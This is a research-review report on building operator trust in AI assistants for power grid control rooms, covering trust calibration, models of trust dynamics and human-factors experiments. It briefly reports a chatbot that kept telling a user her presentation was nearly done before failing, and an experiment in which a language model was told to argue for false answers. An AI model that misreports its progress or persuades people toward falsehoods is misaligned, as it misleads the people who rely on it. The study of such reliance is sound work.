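# Building trust in an operator's assistant by starting with routine tasks

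## The proposal to start with routine tasks

Trained operators run power grids, railways and air traffic, mostly from control rooms. Some now work with an AI assistant, software that helps with some tasks while the operator stays responsible for the result. Whoever introduces such an assistant has to choose which tasks it should handle first. Researchers at RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, have suggested starting with routine work and moving to emergencies later. The suggestion seems sensible and may well be right, but it makes several separate claims about trust and mental effort in a couple of sentences.

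### Work in a grid control room

*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes the work of grid operators, also known as dispatchers. They manage the flow of power on the lines, handle maintenance outages and the connection of new equipment, and above all prevent blackouts. When a line is about to carry too much power, they can change how the lines connect so that the power takes another route. They can also adjust production, cut consumption by a few percent or draw on batteries. Dispatchers work out which action will help largely by hand, trying one after another in a simulator and checking the results. They have forecasts in five-minute steps for the next few hours, but using them takes a lot of typing and many simulation runs. Dispatchers also rely on experience for much of their work, and it can take them months to build that up on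 an unfamiliar system.

Control rooms have coped with growing complexity by adding applications and screens. Marot and colleagues think this was manageable for up to about ten applications. Dispatchers now face dozens of screens and must work out for themselves which alarms are related and which to handle first. Wind and solar power make this harder, because flows shift more and the usual remedies may stop working. The RTE team expects the volume of data that dispatchers must consider to grow by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The result is high workload. Workload, which the RTE researchers call cognitive load, is the mental demand of the work relative to the operator's capacity, so ten alarms that are easy for a veteran can overwhelm a newcomer.

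The time available matters as much as volume. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked operators at TenneT to think aloud in the control room. TenneT runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany. A day ahead, the operators had plenty of time but could not be sure where the grid would be congested. In real time, they knew exactly what was wrong but had almost no time to fix it.

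A routine task is one that comes up frequently and in which errors do little harm and are usually easy to correct. Examples include entering data, repeating a simulation with a fresh forecast, and noting that a line is back in service after maintenance. A critical task is rare and often urgent, and an error in it can cause serious harm. The standard example is responding to a sudden line loss that pushes neighbouring lines past their safety limits.

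The line between the two is less clear than the definitions suggest. Marot and colleagues describe a dispatcher who starts watching two areas of a grid at 7:00. Forecasts show a possible incident in the first area at about 9:00, with three remedies that would be available afterwards, and another in the second area at about 8:30, with a single remedy that only works in advance. The dispatcher has a couple of minutes to decide whether to use that remedy, based on a forecast that may be wrong. In the first area, waiting proves to be the best choice because the problem has disappeared by the 8:00 simulation. Nothing has broken in this example, but the dispatcher relies on routinely refreshed forecasts to make a decision that could matter a great deal, so an error in the routine task may have serious consequences.

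### What the RTE researchers suggest

Marot and colleagues make the proposal briefly, in a section on design guidelines. They write that research on power systems mainly tries to deal with the most critical situations. (Some of RTE's own work, on software agents that raise an alarm when they are unsure of an action, also starts closer to critical situations.) They recommend studying regular situations first and then gradually adding more two-way interaction, in which either the operator or the assistant can start an exchange. For operators, they think it useful to begin with "the most routine but sometimes time-consuming tasks with often low added value", because "building trust in the first place should be easier" and the assistant would already be lightening the dispatchers' mental load.

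In the version they published in conference proceedings in 2022, Marot and colleagues dropped the contrast with traditional research and put the regular situations "before considering worst-case scenarios". This small edit makes it clearer that the idea is a sequence, with the hard cases last.

Both versions present this as design advice, without an experiment to test it, so "should be easier" is a prediction. The researchers don't list the routine tasks they have in mind, and they leave a fuller catalogue of task types to future work. Elsewhere in the paper, they warn of the main danger of a persuasive assistant, which is that operators could come to rely on it too heavily and lose their expertise.

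The proposal has one supporting reference, a 2018 journal article by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley called *Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design*. A level of automation is a step on a scale from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) summarises Endsley's view that these levels are useful, but that designers need a broader model of how people oversee autonomous systems, in which the level is one variable among several. Judging by that summary, the article is relevant to how much of a task to automate, but it is not evidence that operators come to trust an assistant sooner if they first use it for easy work.

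Marot and colleagues cite Endsley (2018) right after the words about low added value, so perhaps they meant it to support only the idea that tedious tasks suit automation. The cited work, *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, is a talk from April 2018. It says that automation can be useful for certain tasks, but most of it is about a drawback of automation that Endsley calls the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its human overseers are to notice critical information and to be able to take over.

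Kaber raises a related worry about cars, which were automated in the order that the RTE researchers recommend. Carmakers first automated the response to frequent, less severe hazards and left the rare, severe ones to the driver. Drivers who let the car handle minor hazards practise less and may be worse prepared for severe ones. This argument rests on reasoning about design, without crash statistics, and dispatchers get far more training than motorists do. Still, it shows that starting with easy tasks is not necessarily the cautious choice.

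### Levels of automation

Endsley and Kiris proposed a five-level scale in 1995. MITRE, an American research organisation, lists the levels as none, decision support, consensual AI, monitored AI and full automation. The table applies each level to an invented case in which a line will overload in an hour.

| Level | Who does what | The overloaded line |
|---|---|---|
| None | The operator decides and acts | The dispatcher spots the overload, tests remedies in the simulator and orders the switching |
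| Decision support | The software advises; the operator decides and acts | The assistant shows three ways to reroute the power; the dispatcher picks one, or none, and gives the order |
| Consensual AI | The software chooses, and acts once the operator agrees | The assistant picks one switching plan and carries it out after the dispatcher accepts it |
| Monitored AI | The software chooses and acts unless the operator objects | The assistant starts the plan after two minutes unless the dispatcher vetoes it |
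| Full automation | The software chooses and acts alone | The assistant reroutes the power and records the change |

Researchers disagree about how useful such scales are. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a position paper by Kaber, doubt that levels of automation help people design complex systems and call the levels "abstractions suffering a crisis of confidence". They object that the levels predict little about how people will perform. The scale is still useful for describing who decides and who acts.

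Starting small can mean giving the assistant easy tasks or giving it little authority. A grid operator might fully automate a routine task by letting software file maintenance records with no human check. Or it might let software advise on a looming overload while a person makes every decision.

The second route already has a real example. TenneT's GridOptions tool, one of the first AI-based decision aids in a grid control room, recommends ways to prevent congestion up to 24 hours ahead. It sets out the evidence for and against several options, and the dispatcher chooses and acts. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, a group that includes Marot and staff of TenneT, place the tool in the most restrained of three modes of working:

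- In AI-assisted full human control, the software gathers and interprets information and may suggest decisions, but only the operator acts.
- In joint decision-making, both can observe, decide and act, and they keep each other informed.
- In full AI-based control, the operator directs self-contained automatic functions and steps in when something fails.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that companies should introduce decision support in increments, so that operators can learn and come to trust it. They would explore the more advanced modes only once there is enough evidence that GridOptions is reliable, robust and explainable. This resembles the RTE advice, and both are design principles not backed by a trial. But the increments here give the assistant more authority rather than moving it from routine tasks to important ones. GridOptions started with preventing congestion, which is important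 work because congestion can set off cascading failures. An assistant's good record in such a role is therefore weak support for starting with routine tasks in particular.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The RTE researchers use the word "trust" without defining it. Most of this field uses the definition from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach a goal, and they limit the term to situations where the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something.

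Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour such as accepting the assistant's suggestion, delegating a job to it or leaving its work unchecked. They draw on social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour unless circumstances interfere, as they often do. A dispatcher may trust the assistant but not use it because switching it on takes longer than doing the job by hand. Another may doubt its answer but accept it because six other alarms are waiting. A log of accepted suggestions is therefore a poor measure of trust, and asking people how much they trust the assistant doesn't reliably predict who will check what.

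Calibration is how closely trust in the assistant for a task matches its real reliability on that task. Overtrust is more trust than the reliability warrants, and undertrust (Lee and See call it distrust) is less. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley had already named the corresponding failures of behaviour misuse, which is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped.

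Lee and See give examples of both too much trust and too little. The automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. A campaign to raise trust would have helped in the paper mills but made things worse on the *Royal Majesty*.

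A little arithmetic shows why the same assistant can deserve a free hand on one task and close checking on another. Let *p* be the chance that a suggestion is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, *H* the harm from an error that slips through, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*.

Suppose the assistant errs once in 100 suggestions, a check takes one minute and catches every error, and an uncaught error in a routine entry takes ten minutes to correct. Each check then saves an average of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 minutes but takes 1 minute, so a dispatcher who stops checking is being sensible. But suppose an uncaught error in an emergency switching order does harm equivalent to 10,000 minutes. At the same error rate, each check saves an average of 100 minutes. Even if time is so short that each minute of checking counts as ten, checking is still clearly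 right.

The numbers are made up, but the point does not depend on them. In this example the assistant is equally reliable on both tasks, so the dispatcher would be right to trust it equally on both. But a habit of not checking, which is sensible on routine tasks, becomes dangerous if the dispatcher carries it over to emergencies. If the assistant is also less reliable in emergencies, trust learned on routine work will be too high as well.

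*How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) proposes aiming for moderate-to-high trust and treats the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust. It combines surveys of 711 people about police facial recognition and 227 about biometric payments, all of whom watched a short video and then rated a system they only imagined in use. Beltrão and colleagues started from this range as an assumption, so the surveys cannot confirm it. The range is also hard to reconcile with strict calibration, because the right amount of trust depends on the system. Still, the proposal seems sound as a warning against treating the highest trust score as the best one.

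Lee and See also describe the functional specificity of trust, which is how far a person distinguishes between the assistant's functions. A dispatcher with highly specific trust might rely on the assistant for data entry but not trust it with emergency switching. Both high and low specificity are a problem for the RTE proposal. Months of good data entry will do little to make dispatchers trust the assistant in an emergency if their trust is very specific, but if it spreads easily, they may trust the assistant with tasks on which nobody has tested it.

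### Four claims to test

Marot and colleagues state two benefits, easier trust and lower workload. For these to make routine tasks a good way to introduce an assistant into critical work, at least four things have to be true. Two of them, that early errors do little harm and that trust carries over to critical tasks, are implied by the order of the steps more than argued for. Some of the claims could also hold while others fail. For example, every dispatcher could come to trust an assistant with clerical work but never consider its advice in a crisis.

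1. Frequent use builds trust. Routine tasks come up many times in a shift, so operators see the assistant at work far more often than they would in emergencies. For this to teach them anything, they must find out whether it was right. That is not a given in a control room. Marot and colleagues report a common complaint that the consequences of grid operations are poorly monitored, which deprives operators of feedback.

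2. Early errors are cheap. For the grid they mostly are, since someone can correct a wrong entry before it does damage. Trust may follow a different price list. A blunder on a job that the dispatcher could do half asleep might count against the assistant more heavily than a miss on a hard problem.

3. Trust carries over to critical tasks. Without this, the routine phase is useful office automation and little else. And the carry-over is only welcome if the assistant's reliability carries over with it, which is a fact about the software and the situations it meets, whatever the operator feels.

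4. Workload falls when it matters. Removing tedious work frees some time, but the benefit depends on when. If dispatchers do most of their routine work in quiet hours, an assistant that takes it over will make the quiet hours quieter and leave the worst ten minutes of the year as they were.

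## How trust grows through repeated use

The argument for starting with routine tasks depends first on the claim that frequent use builds trust. Psychologists began testing this claim in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly with a simulated dairy. More recent experiments with chatbots raise the possibility that trust is high from the start.

### Muir's stages

Bonnie Muir published the best-known account of how trust in a machine develops in 1994. She borrowed it from research on trust between people in close relationships. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, sets out the stages that Muir expected, in this order:

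- Predictability is how consistently the machine seems to act in a given situation. A dispatcher might notice that the assistant sorts the same kind of alarm in the same way every time.
- Dependability is how far the person can rely on the machine as a whole, rather than on particular things it does.
- Faith is the expectation that the machine will also perform in future situations that its past behaviour doesn't cover.

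If Muir was right, RTE's advice makes sense. Routine tasks let dispatchers observe many similar acts, which they need in order to judge whether the assistant is predictable. Faith comes last, and a dispatcher would need it in an emergency that the assistant has never handled.

In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Neville Moray tested the model in a simulated plant for pasteurising milk. Raw milk flowed from a vat through a heater, and participants tried to pasteurise as much of it as possible. They could run the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and after each session they rated how much they trusted it.

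The stages occurred in reverse order. Faith was the best predictor of overall trust at first, followed later by dependability and finally by predictability. One plausible reason is that newcomers have no record to go on, so any trust they have must come from general expectations.

Some other results also fit poorly with the idea that trust builds gradually. Operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered that trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's output. With a few exceptions, their trust "changed very little with experience". Still, operators used the automation they trusted and checked it less, and they did the job by hand when they distrusted it.

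Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant and trained twelve male students on it for at least eight sessions each. The students then ran nine versions, eight of which had some error in the pump's response, its display or both. Lee dropped three students who had let the main vat run empty. For the other nine, dependability was the best predictor of trust at every point, and alone accounted for 86 to 92% of the variation in trust. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the version published in 2021 as a failed replication of Muir and Moray. Lee then tried engineering students, whom Muir and Moray had also used, and again found that dependability was the best predictor at most points, except that faith became the best predictor once the students felt they understood all the plant's subsystems.

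This doesn't establish a new order of stages, because there were only nine participants and their answers about predictability and dependability were at times too closely correlated to separate. The dependability question also asked how far they could count on the pump to do its job, which is nearly the same as asking how far they trusted it. It is safer to conclude that nobody has shown that trust in machines reliably grows in the order Muir proposed.

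In Lee's data, the students' average trust rose slightly when the pump did exactly what they asked, from an already high 77.5 out of 100 after the first run to 81.7 after the fourth.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

Whether people use automation also depends on how well they think they can do the task themselves. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (John Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with a similar milk plant. (This is the same Lee as in Lee and See, and Moray supervised the work.) Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual.

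In the first experiment, which Lee and Moray published in 1992, even a brief fault affected trust over several trials. Trust could recover while a fault continued, presumably because participants learned to work around it, but it didn't return to its earlier level.

In the second experiment, John Lee also asked participants to rate their self-confidence, meaning how confident they were in running the equipment by hand. He fitted a time-series model, which predicts each value partly from earlier ones. Trust, self-confidence and each person's general leaning towards automatic or manual control together explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use of the automatic controllers. A third experiment produced the same pattern under different faults. In the fourth, participants looked more often at automation they didn't trust, as Muir and Moray had also found.

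In 1994, Lee and Moray reported that people generally chose automatic control when their trust in it was greater than their confidence in themselves, and manual control when the reverse was true.

This complicates the RTE proposal, because routine tasks are the ones dispatchers are surest they can do themselves. A dispatcher could rightly trust an assistant to do data entry well, yet still prefer to type. In an unfamiliar emergency, the dispatcher's self-confidence might fall, and modest trust might be enough for them to use the assistant. This reasoning extrapolates from a toy dairy and leaves out boredom, which gives people a reason to hand over work they are good at. But it suggests that low use of an assistant on routine tasks isn't a sure sign of low trust.

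### Trust as a running count

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) presents a simple mathematical model of how trust changes with each success and failure. Trust ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) and is described by a Beta distribution, a curve over that range. The curve's shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β, which roughly count good and bad experiences, respectively.

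- After a success, α grows by w_s.
- After a failure, β grows by w_f.
- Predicted trust is the mean of the distribution, α / (α + β).

The weights w_s and w_f differ from person to person, as do the starting values of α and β, which represent what the person believed before using the machine.

Suppose a dispatcher starts with α = β = 2, so that trust is 0.5. The assistant then does 100 routine tasks and gets 5 wrong. If successes and failures both have a weight of 1, α becomes 2 + 95 = 97 and β becomes 2 + 5 = 7. Trust is then 97 / 104, or 0.93. The table compares this dispatcher with one who has seen the assistant handle only four critical tasks, all successfully, and with one who gives failures three times the weight. The standard deviation measures the distribution's spread around its mean, so a small one means that trust has settled.

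| Record | α | β | Mean trust | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No use yet | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 100 routine tasks, 5 failures, equal weights | 97 | 7 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 4 critical tasks, no failures, equal weights | 6 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| 100 routine tasks, 5 failures, w_f = 3 | 97 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.03 |

An imperfect record on 100 tasks produces more trust than a perfect record on four, and that trust is much more settled. An assistant might complete 100 routine tasks in a week but take years to encounter four serious emergencies. This is probably the best argument for the RTE order based on frequency alone. However, the model treats all tasks as alike. The 0.93 is trust in the assistant's routine work, and the model has no term for how much of that trust should apply in an emergency.

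The last row shows a different problem. The assistant succeeds 95% of the time, but a dispatcher who gives failures triple weight ends up at 0.85. More experience would barely help. If *r* is the assistant's true success rate, trust in the model eventually settles at

*r* × w_s / (*r* × w_s + (1 − *r*) × w_f).

If the assistant succeeds 95% of the time (*r* = 0.95) and a failure counts three times as much as a success (w_s = 1, w_f = 3), trust settles at 0.95 / 1.10, or about 0.86. Trust settles at the true rate only when the weights are equal. A dispatcher who gives errors more weight could therefore work with a good assistant for a whole career and still trust it too little.

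Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones also raised alerts that were 70, 80 or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. From each person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, the model predicted the rest with a typical error of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's time-series model. Most people's trust fluctuated at first and then settled, as the Beta model implies.

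Not everyone behaved like this. Guo and Yang call some people oscillators because their trust kept swinging up and down. Four of the 39 reported very low trust almost throughout. For people like those four, even many more easy tasks may not build trust.

Trust can also spread between colleagues. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to teams, so that a person's trust in a robot changes with both their own experience of it and how much a teammate trusts it. That seems realistic for a control room, where a newcomer will probably hear what veterans think of the assistant before using it. The model assumes, though, that teammates report their trust honestly.

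### How much more failures count

Researchers agree fairly well that failures change trust more than successes do. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) draws this conclusion from earlier experiments, including Lee and Moray's. Guo and Yang's fitted weights also support it, because the weight for failures (w_f) is generally larger than the weight for successes (w_s).

The size of the difference is much less certain. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues for a ratio of about 1.5 between the trust lost through failures and the trust gained through successes. If that were the ratio of the weights in the Beta model, trust in an assistant that succeeds 95% of the time would settle at about 0.93, which is too close to the actual success rate for many control rooms to notice.

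But the figure is second-hand, and Kalluri says in one place that the meta-analysis covered 69 studies and in another that it covered 142. Kalluri's own computer simulation produced ratios of only 0.07 to 0.55. Kalluri attributes this to the simulated teams repairing trust between failures, so that a bigger loss per failure didn't add up to a bigger loss overall. The simulation shows what its assumptions imply, but it can't settle how human operators behave.

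Such ratios can also arise without bias. Suppose the dispatcher with equal weights has a record of 95 successes and 5 failures. One more success raises trust by about 0.0006, while one more failure lowers it by about 0.009, which is 14 times as much. The failure has a larger effect because the dispatcher already expects success. A sharp drop in trust after an error can therefore be reasonable, and researchers need to estimate the weights themselves to find out whether people overreact.

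### Why operators need to see the outcome

Guo and Yang assume that the person learns right after each task whether the machine succeeded. They list this assumption among the limitations of their model, and it may be the most important limitation in a control room.

Suppose the dispatcher notices only one of the five failures and takes the other four for successes. With equal weights, α becomes 101 and β becomes 3, so trust is 0.97, above the true success rate of 0.95. The standard deviation is still only about 0.02, so frequent use has produced overtrust with little uncertainty.

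Some routine tasks provide feedback on outcomes almost automatically. For example, a load forecast for ten o'clock can be checked against the actual load at ten o'clock. Other tasks never provide this feedback, such as recommending that power be rerouted to prevent an overload. If the dispatcher agrees, the overload doesn't happen, and nobody can tell just by watching whether it would have happened without the rerouting. The RTE team reports that control rooms monitor the consequences of operations poorly, which suggests that this situation is common.

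*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared outcome feedback with the more popular approach of explaining the AI's predictions. In an online experiment, 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They first predicted alone, then saw an AI's predictions and could revise their own. Some also saw which factors influenced the AI's predictions, some learned the real outcome after each couple, and some got both or neither. The study measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI's answer, which this report calls reliance.

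Outcome feedback increased reliance more, and more consistently, than explanations did, but it improved the accuracy of people's predictions only a little. Feedback led some participants to overshoot the AI's advice and others to go against it. Participants were especially likely to go against the advice after they had followed it and then found that their own first guess had been better. Any single outcome is partly luck, and people seem to give too much weight to the latest one. So operators need feedback, and probably also the combined results from many cases.

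### Four experiments with chatbots

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether people learn how reliable an assistant is. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability and rated how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, and could change their answers. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. On the first four questions, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often the participant gave in.

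In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 students in the second did not. Both experiments ended with a question the participant was unsure about. The third randomly assigned 420 students to get this feedback or not. It ended instead with the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer to that question. The fourth recruited adults online, gave all of them feedback, and compared a language model with human advisers.

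The table gives the percentage of participants who switched to the adviser's answer on the final question, after conversations.

| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unsure participants | Yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| 2: unsure participants | No | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3: confident and correct participants | Yes | 67 | – | 21 |
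| 3: confident and correct participants | No | 38 | – | 48 |
| 4: language model | Yes | 90 | 55 | – |
| 4: human adviser | Yes | 51 | 45 | – |

When people received feedback, they followed a previously helpful model far more often than an unhelpful one (67% versus 21% in the third experiment). Without feedback, repeated use had no detectable effect on their choices. In that case, 48% of participants abandoned a correct answer on the advice of a model that had been wrong every time, compared with 38% for a model that had been right every time, a gap that could easily be chance.

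Even without feedback, participants in the second experiment did rate the always-right model as making fewer errors than the always-wrong one. In the first experiment, where participants had feedback, they gave the always-wrong model only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still sided with it 61% of the time. Lee and See describe this gap between trust and reliance, and here it was wide. A control room that surveyed its operators and found them sceptical of an assistant would still not know how often they follow it.

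The 67% figure is less reassuring than it first appears. These participants had correctly learned that the model was right on all four earlier questions. When it got the fifth wrong, two-thirds of them gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Their reliance matched the model's record, as good calibration requires, but the record was a poor guide to the fifth answer. Four questions are very little evidence, and the researchers had set up the record to be misleading. Still, dispatchers would be in much the same position if an assistant did well on routine work and then failed in an emergency.

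Reliance on the language model mostly began high and fell when feedback exposed errors, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to distrust it at first and rely on it more as it proved itself. In the fourth experiment, the model won 83% of first-question disagreements, before it had any record, while human advisers won 50%. After four correct answers, the model's success rate was 90%, which wasn't a statistically significant rise.

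There is also some evidence that reliance grows with use. The comparison of 83% with 90% is slightly unfair, because the model argued for the truth more often on the first question than on the last. The researchers corrected for this in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance and found a rise from 74% to 90%. Outside the laboratory, users of coding agents let more actions through without individual approval as they gain experience. A good record can apparently still increase reliance, but reliance is already high at the start.

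This is a problem for the reasoning behind the RTE proposal, though not necessarily for the proposal itself. Marot and colleagues made it in 2020, before chatbots became widespread, and worried about how to win operators' trust in the first place. If new operators are already inclined to accept what an assistant tells them, a routine phase needs instead to show them where the assistant goes wrong, while its mistakes still do little harm.

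### Using an assistant without trusting it

Muir's stages and the Beta model both assume that the machine's performance drives trust, and the milk-plant experiments suggest that trust then drives use. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, found people who don't fit this pattern. The researchers, from Google and the consultancy Gemic, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025. They used diaries, interviews, and visits to people's homes and offices.

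Many participants kept using chatbots after serious errors because they felt the technology made them more capable. A business owner the researchers call Rhonda asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to do it herself. She was angry but kept using it because she credited AI with much larger improvements in her life. A medical student, Sal, found that a chatbot had invented a key figure in some investment advice. He wasn't put off either, saying that his trust couldn't be broken because he "never had it in the first place."

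Sal has reached none of Muir's stages. He doesn't find the chatbot predictable or dependable, and he has no faith in it, but he uses it every day. Beacock and colleagues conclude that models centred on trust can't fully explain how people behave with conversational AI.

That seems right, but the study's sample makes errors look less damaging than they are. The study recruited people who already used chatbots daily, so it missed anyone who had given up after a bad mistake. It also can't show that AI actually made people more capable, as it acknowledges, and several participants feared that AI was making them less so.

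Lee and Moray's work partly explains users like Sal. People may use a machine they distrust if they think they would do worse alone. The consequences of an error also matter. Much of what a chatbot produces is easy to discard, and even Rhonda had ten hours to recover, but a dispatcher who used an emergency recommendation in the same way might have only ten minutes to correct a mistake.

### How far casual users resemble trained operators

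No experiment described in this section tested working grid dispatchers. The "operators" in Muir and Moray's classic control-room studies were engineering students, though their task resembled supervising a plant. The chatbot studies resemble dispatching even less, and the differences don't all bias the results in the same direction.

Dispatchers' knowledge should give them some protection against being misled. When Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments, they found that language models were almost as successful with false claims as with true ones when participants were only 50% sure of an answer. At 90% confidence, true claims succeeded about 17 percentage points more often, mainly because people who were confident and correct were harder to mislead. Dispatchers know their own grid well, so they should often be confident and correct on routine work, but this is less likely during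 an emergency that nobody has seen before. Students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade, but only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so this result is weak evidence about people with years of professional training.

The form of the advice also matters. In the third experiment, some participants saw a one-line hint with the model's answer instead of a conversation. The hints changed 17% of final answers, compared with 42% for conversations. A tool that lists a few switching options may therefore influence dispatchers less than a fluent assistant that argues for its answer. The students had no financial stake in their answers, whereas dispatchers are accountable for what they do. The model was also instructed to persuade the students, and a grid company is unlikely to buy an assistant that argues for answers despite evidence that they are false.

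In one respect, though, the chatbot experiments may be closer to a control room than the milk plant was. Participants in the milk plant could watch the temperature and output and quickly see how well the automation was working. Dispatchers often can't see whether a recommendation was right, so they are more like the chatbot participants who got no feedback, whose trust in the assistant didn't fall when it performed badly.

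Dispatchers will also differ in how much they trust the assistant at first. A veteran who has seen dozens of applications arrive in the control room may start out distrustful, like the paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers, and a long run of routine successes could win that person's trust. A recruit who has used chatbots since school may accept the assistant's suggestions from the first shift. The same hundred routine tasks could correct the veteran's undertrust without reducing the recruit's overtrust, unless someone makes sure they both learn about the five that went wrong.

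## How mistakes on easy tasks lower trust

If an assistant starts with routine work, its early errors do little damage. When it logs a line as out of service after the line has been restored, a dispatcher can simply correct the entry. But the error can also lower the dispatcher's trust, and that effect is harder to estimate than the damage. The dispatcher may decide that software that gets this wrong shouldn't be used for a switching plan.

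An error can lower trust even when it does no damage. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan their courses with a human adviser in an online simulation. In some versions the adviser overlooked an invalid course, but the adviser or an AI always caught the mistake before the schedule was final. People who had seen a mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use the same adviser again. The AI gained no extra trust by catching errors. Because the adviser was a person, this is only indirect evidence about assistants.

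### Errors that the operator would not have made

In two experiments published in 2006, Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson had participants look for targets with help from an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it made either misses or false alarms, on difficult trials only or on both easy and difficult trials. Participants who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they presumably needed it most. Their overall performance was worse as a result. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

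Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, found a similar but smaller effect on the railways. In the first of three experiments, 33 participants looked at image sequences of people near train tracks. Red highlights, which Müller had placed by hand, marked the people an AI had supposedly detected. Participants rated the AI's work from 0 to 100, giving it an average of 95 when it found everyone, 66 when it missed people who were hard to see, and 54 when it missed people in plain sight.

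Missing someone obvious lowered ratings by 12 points more than missing someone hard to see, but any miss lowered them by at least 29 points. When the AI missed people in plain sight, ratings were about 20 points lower if those people were on the tracks than if they were beside the tracks. Müller had told participants that the AI couldn't judge danger, but they apparently still rated it lower when a miss was dangerous.

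This is somewhat reassuring for the RTE proposal. Errors on routine tasks look bad because they are obvious, but they may also be easier to forgive because little depends on them. In Müller's data, the second effect was at least as large as the first. However, participants only rated the AI and never worked with it. They also rated whole sequences lower than their average rating of the ten images in them (54 compared with 69 for obvious misses), so a few errors may strongly affect an operator's overall judgment.

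### Why an easy mistake seems so revealing

There is a good reason to judge a person harshly for an easy mistake. Suppose a dispatcher thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that a new colleague is competent. A competent colleague gets a simple entry wrong 1% of the time, and an incompetent one 20% of the time. On a hard switching problem, they fail 40% and 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each failure multiplies the odds of competence by the competent person's error rate divided by the incompetent person's:

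- After a wrong entry, the odds are 9 × 1/20 = 0.45, which is a 31% chance that the colleague is competent.
- After a failed switching problem, the odds are 9 × 40/80 = 4.5, which is an 82% chance.

The figures are invented, but they show why one mistake on an easy task can badly damage a reputation while a failure on a hard task does little harm, since competent people rarely make mistakes on easy tasks.

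Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people apply this reasoning to AI even where it doesn't hold, a habit they call human projection. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 multiple-choice maths problems from a school test. It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success had no relation to how difficult people found each problem. The researchers then asked 911 people to predict whether it would solve a given problem, showed them its result on a different one, and asked again. Participants lowered their predictions more after it failed a problem that people find easy than after it failed a hard one, although neither failure was better evidence of how this model would do on other problems.

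Projection also affected people's use of Dewey, a real chatbot that answers parents' questions and sometimes misunderstands them. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents conversations in which Dewey gave useless answers. One group saw misunderstandings a person might have, and a second group saw stranger ones that parents had rated as equally useless. Trust fell 75% more in the second group. Afterwards, 39% of that group chose a link to the chatbot over links to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the first group.

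Projection can also produce overtrust. In another experiment, participants repeatedly delegated maths problems either to a person or to an AI that was better on the hard problems and worse on the easy ones. After 60 rounds with feedback, 34% still chose the AI for everything. That fell to 15% when the researchers removed the AI's name and humanlike manner. A plain interface may therefore help dispatchers notice that an assistant's strengths differ from a colleague's. Even so, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated even after they see evidence that they aren't.

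### Algorithm aversion and its limits

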